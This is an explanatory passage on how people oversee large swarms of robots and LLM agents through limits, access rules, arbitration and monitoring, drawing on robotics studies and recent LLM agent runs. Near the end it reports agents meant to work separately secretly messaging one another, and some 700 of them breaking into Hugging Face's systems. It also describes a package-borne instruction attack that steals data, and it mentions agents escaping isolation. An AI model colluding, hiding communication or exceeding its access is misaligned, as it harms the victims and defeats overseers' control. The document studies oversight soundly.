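# Human oversight of autonomous agent swarms through limits, access rules and arbitration

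## What it means to supervise a swarm without commanding it

Human oversight of agent swarms means keeping people in control of software agents or robots that are too numerous to direct one by one. People set limits before the agents start, decide what each agent can access, and settle conflicts that the agents cannot resolve themselves. Engineers first faced this problem with robots and military drones. It now also arises in programming and mathematics, where companies run hundreds or thousands of agents at once.

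### Agents, swarms and principals

An agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal someone has set. In an LLM agent, a large language model makes the decisions and can use tools such as a database or a command line. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a loop in which such an agent plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model, known as the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it. Chess engines and self-driving cars run similar loops, but LLM agents can take on a far wider range of tasks.

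An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In an imaginary online shop run by 300 LLM agents, 120 set prices, 60 order stock, 100 answer customers and 20 change the shop's code. Their principal is the shop's owner. Customers send the agents requests but are not their principals, and the suppliers' agents have principals of their own.

A swarm is a large group of agents that coordinate mostly among themselves, without a person giving orders to each one. Roboticists often mean something narrower. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes robots that each have little processing power but produce complex behaviour, such as flocking, through local interactions. Groups of LLM agents can be more hierarchical. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports an experiment at the AI company Anthropic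 in which one lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. The group still counts as a swarm because the lead was itself an agent and no person assigned the helpers their tasks.

It can be hard to say whether a swarm is many agents or one. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Conceptualising Agency in Swarms* gives the example of surveillance drones that each map one segment of an area. If a drone fails and its segment stays blank, the swarm is a collection of agents with local goals, but if the other drones cover that segment, the swarm behaves like a single agent with a goal for the whole area. A supervisor needs to know which it is because limiting each member is different from limiting the group.

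### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human control by where a person stands in relation to "the loop", meaning a decision process. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined these positions for weapons, but the definitions also apply to other agents. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, actions go ahead without approval, but a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the actions or watches them. In the shop, a change to the checkout code might wait for the owner's approval, price changes might take effect at once but appear on a screen with a pause button, and replies to customers at night might go out unread.

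Robotics researchers draw a similar distinction between management by consent and management by exception. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* cites a finding that fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise at once, rises sharply when the supervisor switches from consent to exception. This makes on-the-loop supervision attractive, but it can be supervision in name only. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to make a practical difference.

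People also use "human in the loop" loosely, for arrangements that would fit any of the three definitions. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's case for dropping the phrase, uses adaptive cruise control to show why. The driver who switches the system on and off is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. DiNapoli also describes an imagined swarm of autonomous drones to which all three labels could apply. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, makes the same point about an air-to-air missile. The pilot decides to launch, which puts a human in the loop, but the missile then finds its target with its own radar, which puts the human out of the loop.

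The labels are still useful, but each needs a named decision attached to it. An owner who approves a pricing policy every Monday is in the loop for the policy but may be out of the loop for the thousands of price changes that follow.

### Commands, limits, access rules and rulings

A command tells an agent which of its available actions to take, as in "Agent 14, reorder the blue kettles now." A boundary condition forbids some of those actions and leaves the agent free to choose among the rest. An access rule determines which actions are available in the first place, since an agent without the password to the payment account cannot make payments. A ruling decides between two agents' choices when each is permitted but they conflict.

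The shop's owner can use all three indirect methods. The owner sets a boundary condition that no price may move by more than 10 per cent in a day, and an access rule that only the stock agents can reach the payment account. The owner makes a ruling when a pricing agent proposes cutting the price of winter coats to clear the warehouse, but a stock agent proposes holding it because the next delivery is late. Neither has broken a limit, so the agents pass the question up to the owner, which is called escalation. The owner decides to hold the price until the delivery arrives.

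*Delegation Architectures*, Miller's paper on keeping operators in charge of unmanned military vehicles, distinguishes five kinds of instruction a supervisor can give a subordinate: a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to include, or a policy that ranks outcomes as better and worse. Only the things to avoid are boundary conditions in the strict sense. Miller's example is an instruction not to fly through a certain valley, which leaves every other route open. Indirect control removes orders to individual agents, but every swarm still needs at least one positive instruction, because without a goal the agents would have nothing to do.

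A limit can also become a command if it is narrow enough. A rule that a kettle must be priced between £10 and £30 leaves a pricing agent plenty to decide, but a rule that sets both the minimum and the maximum at £19.99 leaves it nothing. How much choice the agent has left matters more than how the rule is worded.

Some systems let people both set limits for a swarm and steer it directly. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), 31 people used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots search for a target. Tapping a cell on the map marked it as a hazard for the robots to avoid, which sets a limit. Swiping pushed nearby robots in the direction of the swipe, which is much closer to a command. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) found that full manual control gave people the most authority over a swarm but took more mental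 effort than setting the task and leaving the movements to an automated helper. Participants still asked for a way to take over manually, which would help if the swarm split or scattered.

A harder case is moving half of a group to another task. Suppose the owner wants 60 of the 120 pricing agents to answer customers in the weeks before Christmas. The owner could tell 60 agents to switch, or could halve the computing budget for pricing and raise the one for customer service. Customers would see much the same result either way. Telling the agents to switch is a command, because the owner picks who moves and the order has no further effect once they have moved. Changing the budgets is a change of limits, because it leaves that choice to the agents and the smaller budget keeps limiting pricing work until somebody changes it.

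OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a real instance, from an effort in which a single group had about 10,000 agents. When some agents solved a related problem, staff moved others off their own problems and prompted them with the new solution. This was a command, since people chose both the task and the agents to work on it. But unlike the order to agent 14, it redirected many agents at once and left the methods to them, so the staff's work did not grow with the size of the group. Supervisors can combine occasional orders of this kind with indirect control, but they cannot steer thousands of agents one at a time.

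Martin's experiment shows how much a swarm can do with very few commands. Anthropic gave its 1,000 agents 60 mathematical statements to prove, ending with Fermat's Last Theorem, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer, with no internet connection. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions. No researcher steered the work, and the team finished in 28.7 hours. An earlier effort, in which a researcher directed dozens of agents, had taken 11 days. The new team was also far larger and ran a different model, so the time saved is little evidence of the researcher's value. The task was also unusually well suited to indirect control, because Lean automatically rejects faulty proofs. No comparable checker exists for whether a refund is fair or a price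 is sensible.

In an account of how its engineers contain agents, Anthropic says that once a hard boundary limits what an agent can reach, people can let it run without approving each action.

### Where the idea comes from

Work on supervising robots first suggested that one person can look after a group by judging its overall progress and leaving the movements to the machines. A second line of work began with software. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the "social laws" that Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed in 1995, constraints that a designer imposes to prevent coordination failures while each agent keeps its freedom of action. Later researchers distinguished making a forbidden act impossible (regimentation) from detecting and punishing it (enforcement). Others, including Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues, looked for models in how animals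 and people keep social order. The contrast between rules and commands was already familiar in political thought. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek contrasted a permanent framework of laws, within which individuals make their own decisions, with direction by a central authority. Large groups of LLM agents arrived in 2025 and 2026, including the swarm that the software company Cursor used to build a web browser, according to Fortune's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026).

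### The argument for indirect control

The case for supervising swarms in this way has five premises:

1. People cannot follow every agent.
2. They can express what they want as limits, access rules and procedures for disputes.
3. The agents keep to these.
4. If each agent keeps to them, the group's results are acceptable.
5. When something fails, people notice and can act in time.

Therefore indirect control is enough.

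The shop's numbers make the first premise plausible. If each of the 300 agents acts once a minute and the owner needs ten seconds to judge an action, the owner can judge only six of every 300 actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues more generally that agents act too fast and too often for the human who is legally responsible for them to control. More staff would solve only part of the problem, because, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes, when one agent delegates to others in a chain, nobody ever sees the intermediate results individually. But the first premise shows only that direct command is unavailable, and gives no reason to think that the alternative works.

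That burden falls first on the second premise, and the limit on price changes already shows a weakness in it. The owner wanted to stop agents from exploiting customers, but an agent that raises a price by 10 per cent every day stays within the limit and nearly doubles the price in a week (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). The owner could add a weekly limit, but would have to foresee the need for it. For unforeseen circumstances, Miller proposes a policy that ranks outcomes in advance, which helps to the extent that the owner can express a preference such as "fair prices" in terms that the agents will apply as intended.

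Whether agents keep to their limits depends largely on how people impose them. A password that never enters an agent's sandbox cannot leak from it, whatever the agent attempts. A written instruction offers no such assurance, and older research on how agents handle norms is less help here than it seems. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that this research assumed the experimenter had built the agents' mechanism for handling norms. With a language model, the mechanisms at work may be unknown.

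The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook, because it can fail while every agent behaves as it should. If each of the 60 stock agents may spend up to £2,000 a day, then on a morning when they all see a bargain they can commit £120,000 between them. A shop with £80,000 in the bank would be in trouble, although no agent had broken its limit. A cap on total spending would prevent this failure. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the problem is general and that safety properties often don't carry over from single agents to groups, citing work showing that agents which each accept correction can form a group that does not.

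Speed, which made indirect control necessary, also threatens the fifth premise. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency shutdowns and rollbacks might not be effective, particularly when actions are irreversible. For example, the owner can restore yesterday's prices but cannot call back a parcel that a customer has opened. The human supervisor is another weak point. Hussein and Abbass report that supervisors with too little to do become onlookers and get much worse at stepping in when a system fails, which is a risk for an owner who has delegated nearly everything.

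The premises do not all have to hold perfectly. The second, third and fourth connect what people want to what the group does, and the fifth provides a fallback if that connection fails. If the owner can detect problems quickly and reverse the agents' actions, loopholes in the limits are tolerable. Where nobody can undo the damage, the second, third and fourth premises have to hold almost without exception. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) questions whether an outside supervisor can achieve this in fast-changing groups of agents, and proposes building the rules and checks into the system itself, which would interpret, enforce and revise its own norms. Corrections might come sooner, but people would no longer be the only ones setting the limits.

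## How many agents people can supervise

The case for indirect control assumes that people cannot follow every agent. The number they can follow depends on how long an agent works well on its own and how much attention it then needs. Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out and use a formula to calculate it from these two quantities.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* describes a simple robot that drives in the direction its user sets until it meets a rock or a tree, then stops and waits. The longer the user ignores it, the more likely it is to be standing still. Its neglect time is how long the user can ignore it before its progress drops below an acceptable level. Its interaction time is how long the user then needs to get it moving again, including the time to look at the scene and decide what to do.

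One full cycle lasts for the neglect time plus the interaction time, and the robot occupies its user only during the interaction. Its share of the user's attention is therefore:

interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

If every robot takes the same share, the number of robots that fit into one person's attention is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

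If a robot can work for 60 seconds without help and then needs 12 seconds of help, the fan-out is 60 ÷ 12 + 1 = 6. While the user helps one robot, the other five keep working, and helping those five takes the 60 seconds until the first robot needs help again.

Delays bring the number down quickly. Suppose the user must wait 18 seconds for a robot's camera picture to load each time they turn to it. The user cannot help another robot in that time, so each interaction now takes 30 seconds, and the fan-out falls to 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3.

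Robots may also have to wait for the user. A fan-out of six is calculated as if the robots needed help in perfect rotation, but real robots get stuck at random moments, sometimes several at once. If the times vary randomly around the same averages, as in standard queueing models, each of the six robots waits about 17 seconds for the user's attention, and at a typical moment four are working instead of five. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) proposes letting each robot decide whether to join the queue or carry on without help and risk a failure. When agents in a swarm escalate disputes, those disputes also join the queue.

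One person can supervise more robots if each robot needs less help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports how much human help a robot needed while it learned to handle objects. In a task with a test tube, it needed 42 seconds of help for 1,365 seconds of its own work, so ten such robots would keep one person busy for about 31 per cent of the time. In an easier task with a disk, ten robots would take up 8.5 per cent. At these rates, one person could help at most about 32 robots with the test tube or 117 with the disk. These figures are projected from a single robot, and even at an average load of 31 per cent, several robots could need help at the same time.

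For the owner of the imaginary shop, the formula is more useful in reverse, to work out how long each agent must be able to run unattended. If checking on one agent takes ten seconds, an owner who does nothing else all day can keep up with all 300 only if each can be left alone for 2,990 seconds, or about 50 minutes.

A longer neglect time is not always better. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot driving at half speed takes twice as long to reach the next rock, which doubles its neglect time without helping the user. They also imagine a robot that works alone for hours but accepts instructions only in formal logic, so writing the instructions takes more time than the robot saves. Anyone who replaces orders with limits has a similar problem, because time spent writing and repairing the limits is also interaction time, even though most of it comes before the agents start.

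### What the formula assumes

The formula treats agents as independent, an assumption that Crandall and Cummings (2007) also state for their own work on robot teams. The formula also assumes that each agent needs individual attention, and that helping one takes no longer when there are more of them. Olsen and Goodrich themselves doubt the last assumption, since a user with more robots has more to remember about what each was doing. Adding robots can also stop being useful before the user runs out of attention. For example, a third robot doesn't help in a search for two targets if each robot can find one.

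Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* showed how to measure this quantity in practice. Users assigned goals to simulated robots in a search task, and the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, according to a summary in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). The 2014 paper had people steer whole groups of simple robots and found some tasks in which performance did not level off.

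The number of agents one person can supervise may be higher or lower when the agents aren't independent. If a stock agent in the shop enters a wrong delivery date and 40 pricing agents rely on it, all 40 may need the owner at once, and an average neglect time then doesn't predict the owner's load. But agents that cover for one another's failures need less help than agents working alone. And if one instruction can serve 50 agents, the interaction time per agent falls to a fiftieth, which is how one person could run a swarm of more than a hundred robots.

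### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held six field exercises at army training sites in a programme called OFFSET. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, report on the last, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Their team had 44 ground robots and 139 drones, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). Two trained commanders took shifts, each running the swarm alone through a virtual-reality headset. The robots had to gather intelligence in a mock town, find a high-value target and secure it. Printed tags stood in for civilians, enemies and bombs, and a robot that came too close to an active bomb had to stop its task until it reached a "medic".

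The commanders rarely gave orders to a particular robot. Planners divided each mission into phases beforehand, and the commander then started all or part of the plan. During the mission, the commander could add tactics such as surveying the outside of a building or cordoning off an area. A central program, the dispatcher, picked nearby vehicles with the right equipment unless the commander named specific ones. The robots found their own routes, and a drone with a low battery could swap places with a fresh one. Adams, quoted by Oregon State University, compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

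The commander's display grouped vehicles by the tactic they shared, and a synthetic voice announced when a tactic had failed. One picture of the display shows six groups setting off, which the fan-out formula would count as six things to supervise, however many robots each group contained. The workload grows with the number of tactics under way and the number that fail, so adding ten drones to an existing group may add almost no work for the commander.

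Every ten minutes, the commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue. Sensors also recorded signs of mental, spoken, auditory and physical effort, and an algorithm combined these with a modelled value for visual effort to estimate overall workload continuously. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 per cent counted as overload. Adams and colleagues nevertheless write that the commanders frequently crossed the overload threshold, which is consistent with that figure if the crossings were short. The commanders completed their missions, often in difficult conditions.

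This is good evidence that one person can direct a hundred robots, but weaker evidence that one person can oversee them. Workload estimates measure how hard-pressed a commander was, but a commander who doesn't notice that a drone has misread a tag feels no extra load. The sample was also only two people, both trained on the system by the team that built it. The count of one person also covers only whoever gives the orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another OFFSET team, lists five human roles behind its swarm: a commander who set objectives, an operator, an engineer who looked after the robots' condition, a field operations officer and support staff on the ground.

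### Steering is cheaper than watching

Smaller experiments separate the effort of tracking robots from the effort of commanding them. In *From One to Many*, Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people to stop small robots from wandering out of an arena about two metres wide. Between one and 15 of the 15 robots moved for one, three or five minutes, while the rest stood still. A single button made every moving robot spin and change direction, so commanding 15 robots was as simple as commanding one. Participants still found the task harder and reported feeling more agitated as the number of moving robots rose, although results for neighbouring numbers, such as 13 and 15, often did not differ measurably. They had to watch every moving robot because any of them could leave the arena.

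That result seems to contradict *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey that cites experiments in which workload did not change significantly with swarm size, as long as people controlled the swarm as a group. The difference probably depends on what counts as failure. People can ignore a straggler when they need only the flock's average position, but not when they must prevent every escape. For the same reason, the shop owner will find it easier to keep average prices competitive than to prevent every illegal sale.

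In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested people who watched drones without controlling them. Across two online studies, a total of 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. Small changes in the number of drones from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy. When the number changed by eight or more, accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

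The workload people reported also depended on the previous clip. They generally found 16 drones no harder, and sometimes easier, after a clip with 14 than after another clip with 16. After a clip with 18, they found 16 as hard or harder, as if the effort of the larger swarm had not worn off. Large jumps in either direction removed this effect. A company that plans to go from 20 agents to 200 might therefore do better to add them in small steps, although a seven-second colour test is very different from supervising software for an afternoon. Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most such monitoring, leaving the operator to set tasks and deal with new problems. They also consider it impractical to name one swarm size that people can manage, because the limit varies so much with the task.

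### Leaders, beacons and swarm-wide settings

An operator can influence a group of robots in several ways without commanding each one. One way is to steer a leader that the others follow. Another is to place a beacon, a real or virtual marker that nearby robots respond to. To have a street searched, the operator puts a beacon there without choosing which robots will go. Some systems use virtual pheromones, marks that attract or repel robots much as scent trails guide ants. The operator can also change a setting across the swarm, such as the distance each robot keeps from its neighbours. Reducing that distance pulls the group together.

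Wattearachchi and colleagues class leaders as direct influence, and beacons and settings as indirect. With all three, a single action can affect 20 robots or 2,000, which matters more for the supervisor's workload than whether the influence is direct. They fail in different ways. A flock that depends on a leader follows it into a wall, a beacon does nothing for robots out of its range, and a new setting reaches every robot, including those for which the old one was right.

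*Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a more elaborate version, which its developers tried at an earlier OFFSET exercise. The user marks regions on a map to set how the swarm should divide its time, for example by giving one block 60 per cent. Each robot keeps comparing where the swarm has been with where it should have been, and moves to reduce the difference. The user can leave the map alone until priorities change.

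People can also help a swarm by making judgements instead of directing it. *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) presents a search-and-rescue simulator in which the drones divide the targets among themselves. The operator looks at blurred camera images as they sharpen and says whether each shows a casualty, which can save a drone an unnecessary trip. The operator can also state preferences, which the allocation program treats as constraints.

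How much supervision is possible depends on whether the swarm has a central node. In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) conclude that approving each decision is virtually impossible in a fully decentralised swarm, where behaviour emerges from many local interactions. Real-time supervision also works badly there, but people can still review the swarm at intervals and set constraints in advance. For missions where failure could cost lives, they prefer a central node because the human then deals with one decision-maker. Their comparison rests on trends in earlier studies rather than a new experiment, but OFFSET's dispatcher fits it well. Even with good communication, an order at the wrong moment can break up a pattern that the robots are still forming, so waiting sometimes helps.

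### Whether approving each action works

A person's attention can run out even when they supervise only one LLM agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

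Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or is stopped.) Anthropic interprets the two trends as people switching from approving every step to watching for trouble. In the previous section's terms, they move from in the loop to on the loop.

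That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of safety. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The rate also does not count harmful actions that nobody interrupted. On Anthropic's general service for software developers, 87 per cent of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 per cent in highly complex ones. Claude Code may have partly made up for this, since it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

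By August 2026 Anthropic had more direct evidence about approvals. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. That rate alone proves little, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. The company therefore paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent when it followed 50 or more other requests.

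Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) reviews each action instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of those it let through. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a human would therefore have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone, while interrupting people all day.

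The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in these figures, because they support the new default in a product it sells. However, its data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between users and their projects may explain some of the gap.

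The programmer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points to the other 11 per cent. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he asks for independent confirmation and describes an attack he doubts any classifier could catch, in which a software package contains instructions to download a harmless-sounding helper that then steals data. He would rather run agents that cannot reach anything worth stealing.

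Approval seems to work better when people are asked for it less often. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. Some of the rejected plans will have been safe ones that the user disliked. Still, a plan gives a person something substantial to judge, and one decision covers everything that follows from it. The shop's owner probably achieves more in an hour spent on next month's pricing policy than in an hour spent approving individual prices. Vorwerck (2026) observes in *Running auto mode in production* that clicking "approve" also becomes the bottleneck when several agents run in parallel.

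### Ten thousand agents and one proof

No one could have approved each action the agents took in OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The problem asks whether, under the equations for fluid flow, the speeds in a flow that starts smoothly can grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI reports that, about 88 hours after the first agent started, its agents proved that they can. A group of about 10,000 agents, one of several, found the proof, and work on the problem generated 2.7 million messages.

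According to the company's account, the staff's part came down to a short series of decisions:

- They chose the problems, which included the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones.
- They gave different groups different versions of the question. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
- They kept the agents isolated and monitored. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
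- They ordered the switch to Navier–Stokes already described, after nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.
- They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
- They moved the agents to a newer version of the model when one became available.

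Reading all the messages was impractical. At five seconds each, 2.7 million messages take 3,750 hours, so 43 people would have had to read without a break for the whole 88 hours. They would still have missed most of the agents' working, because the messages were only a small part of what the agents wrote. The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 48,000 for every message sent.

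People didn't need to do any of that reading to establish that the proof was correct. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, translated the proof into Lean and verified it in a further 17 hours. Lean checks only the finished proof, so the result holds however many agents were confused or approaches were abandoned along the way. People must still check that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove, but that statement is much shorter than the proof.

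The check shows only that the proof is correct. Only the monitoring could reveal whether the agents had tried to get out of their isolation. The check also cannot show where an idea came from, which was soon disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on a similar approach to the problem. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of hearing about their progress and adopting their method, and that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied it. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Settling such a question requires records of what the agents read and what went into their training.

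Most work has no equivalent of Lean. If the shop's agents answer 10,000 customers in a week, the owner can read a random 100 of the replies. If one reply in a hundred is bad, the owner has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad reply (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), and after a few weeks will have a fair idea of the rate. But if only one of the 10,000 replies makes a ruinous promise, the chance of finding it is 1 per cent. Sampling therefore suits common, minor mistakes, but for rare, serious ones the owner needs either a checker that looks at every reply, though it will miss some mistakes, or a limit that stops agents from making binding promises at all.

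### Should large swarms be allowed?

Tom Davenport, who has co-written a book on AI agents, concludes from such numbers in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that swarms have gone too far. He argues that agents need a human in the loop, which is possible for "perhaps fewer than ten" of them. Beyond that number, he thinks neither one person nor a group can keep track of what the agents are doing, and he argues that the law should ban large swarms. He notes that even proponents of having agents monitor one another regard the method as an unsolved problem.

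Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected people to run groups of agents as managers run companies, by designing the organisation and delegating the work. He withdraws that prediction in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026). He describes the human coordination of the Navier–Stokes run as remarkably thin, with a few groups, one change of direction and some passing on of ideas, while the agents worked out the rest among themselves. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The two accounts are compatible because the mathematicians directed the effort without organising the work inside it.

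Davenport asks whether people can keep track of agents, while Mollick asks whether people need to organise them, so both could be right. Davenport offers no measurement for his figure of ten, but it is a reasonable estimate of how many agents a person can follow individually, as it is close to the six in the worked example and Olsen and Wood's eight. It justifies a ban only if following agents individually is the only acceptable form of oversight, and the OFFSET commanders directed far more than ten robots without doing so.

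Mollick's observation is about getting work done. It doesn't mean that agents will organise themselves in ways their owners would accept, and he acknowledges this by citing an incident, also cited by Davenport, in which agents' skill at coordinating was the problem. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that it meant to work separately. They found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

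A ban based on the number of agents would also be poorly targeted. It would treat 10,000 agents proving theorems in isolation the same as 10,000 agents with passwords to live bank accounts, and it would permit nine agents with those passwords. How much damage a swarm can do before anyone notices depends at least as much on what its agents are allowed to do and what they can access as on how many there are.

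## Boundary conditions: limits set before the agents act

The second premise of the argument for indirect control is that people can turn what they want into rules. A limit that every agent obeys can still fall short of what its author wanted, because it may make the agents' work impossible or fail to prevent the harm the author had in mind.

### Kinds of limit

Limits differ in what they restrict and in how strictly they apply. The owner of the imaginary shop might set these five:

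| What it restricts | Limit | Force | How the owner imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | No deliveries to addresses abroad | Hard | Regimentation: the order form rejects foreign addresses |
| Time | Changes to the checkout code only between 2 and 5 a.m. | Soft | Enforcement: a log flags other changes, and the owner suspends any agent that had no good reason |
| Spending | £2,000 a day for each stock agent | Hard | Regimentation: the payment program declines anything above it |
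| Rate | No price moves by more than 10 per cent in a day | Hard | Enforcement: a nightly check reverses larger changes and suspends the agent for a day |
| Type of action | No legal advice to customers | Hard | Enforcement: the owner reads a sample of replies and withdraws agents that break the rule |

An agent must never break a hard limit, but it may break a soft one when no permitted option exists. For example, if a soft limit delays repairs until 2 a.m. and the checkout fails at noon, a code agent can repair it without waiting.

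Some hard limits can't be regimented (made impossible to breach), only enforced (by detecting and punishing breaches). For example, the owner never wants agents to give legal advice, but no program can recognise it in every wording, so the owner has to look for breaches afterwards. Soft limits are difficult to regiment because the program that blocks the action must also recognise when the exception applies. The third premise concerns whether LLM agents respect limits that exist only in writing.

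### Social laws

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) uses the example of a building at Stanford with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single person could program them all. If everyone wrote whatever they liked, the robots would have to either negotiate at every step or flood a central controller with requests to resolve conflicts. A convention such as keeping to the right prevents head-on collisions without messages or a controller. Shoham and Tennenholtz call such a convention a social law. It is a set of constraints fixed in advance, each of which specifies an action and the situations in which agents may not take it.

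The designer of a law lists the situations that agents may need to reach, such as every square of a floor. Shoham and Tennenholtz call the law useful if, from any situation on the list, every agent has a lawful plan that is certain to bring it to any other on the list, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A law that forbade all movement would prevent every collision, but it would not be useful because no robot could reach another square. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent with fewer moves.

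Their traffic laws show the difference this makes. Take a floor of 16 squares on which two robots collide if they enter the same square. If the robots cannot see one another, every robot can follow these arrows, moving one square at each step:

```
↓ ← ← ←
→ → ↓ ↑
↓ ← ← ↑
→ → → ↑
```

The arrows form a single loop through all 16 squares. The robots follow one another round it and never collide, and each can reach any square within 15 steps. But a robot on the second square of the second row needs all 15 steps to reach the square on its left, because it has to travel almost the whole loop. The law also leaves the robot no choices, so it is really a set of commands.

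One-way lanes work better if each robot can see the squares around it. In this example, the rows run left, right, left and right from top to bottom, and the columns run down, up, down and up from left to right. The robot that arrives first at a crossing goes first, and in a tie the robot travelling along a column has priority. The same trip now takes three steps (up, left, down), and each robot chooses its own route.

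Shoham and Tennenholtz's full version lays the lanes over a much larger floor and adds rules that keep robots from blocking one another. They proved that on a floor of n by n squares, with few robots for its size, a trip that would take t steps on an empty floor takes about t + 2n steps. A trip that would take n steps on an empty floor therefore takes about three times as long.

They wrote those laws by hand. Finding a useful law by computer, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since 30 possible prohibitions give about a billion combinations and 60 give about a billion billion.

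The result describes the worst case, and a designer has to solve the problem only once, before the agents start. Shoham and Tennenholtz also proved that the problem becomes manageable if the agents are modular, meaning that an agent's state divides into a few parts and only a few laws affect each part. For example, a robot's position may depend on the traffic laws but not on a law about shutting windows. So the shop's owner should keep the rules for prices, refunds and code as separate as possible. A rule that lets a pricing agent cut prices only while fewer than five refunds are open makes prices depend on refunds, and each such rule makes the whole set harder to check.

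All of these guarantees assume that every agent obeys. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that this assumption may fail when each agent has a different designer, because some designers may find it irrational to follow a law. The shop's suppliers, for instance, have agents with no obligation to the shop's owner.

### Events that a supervisor cannot forbid

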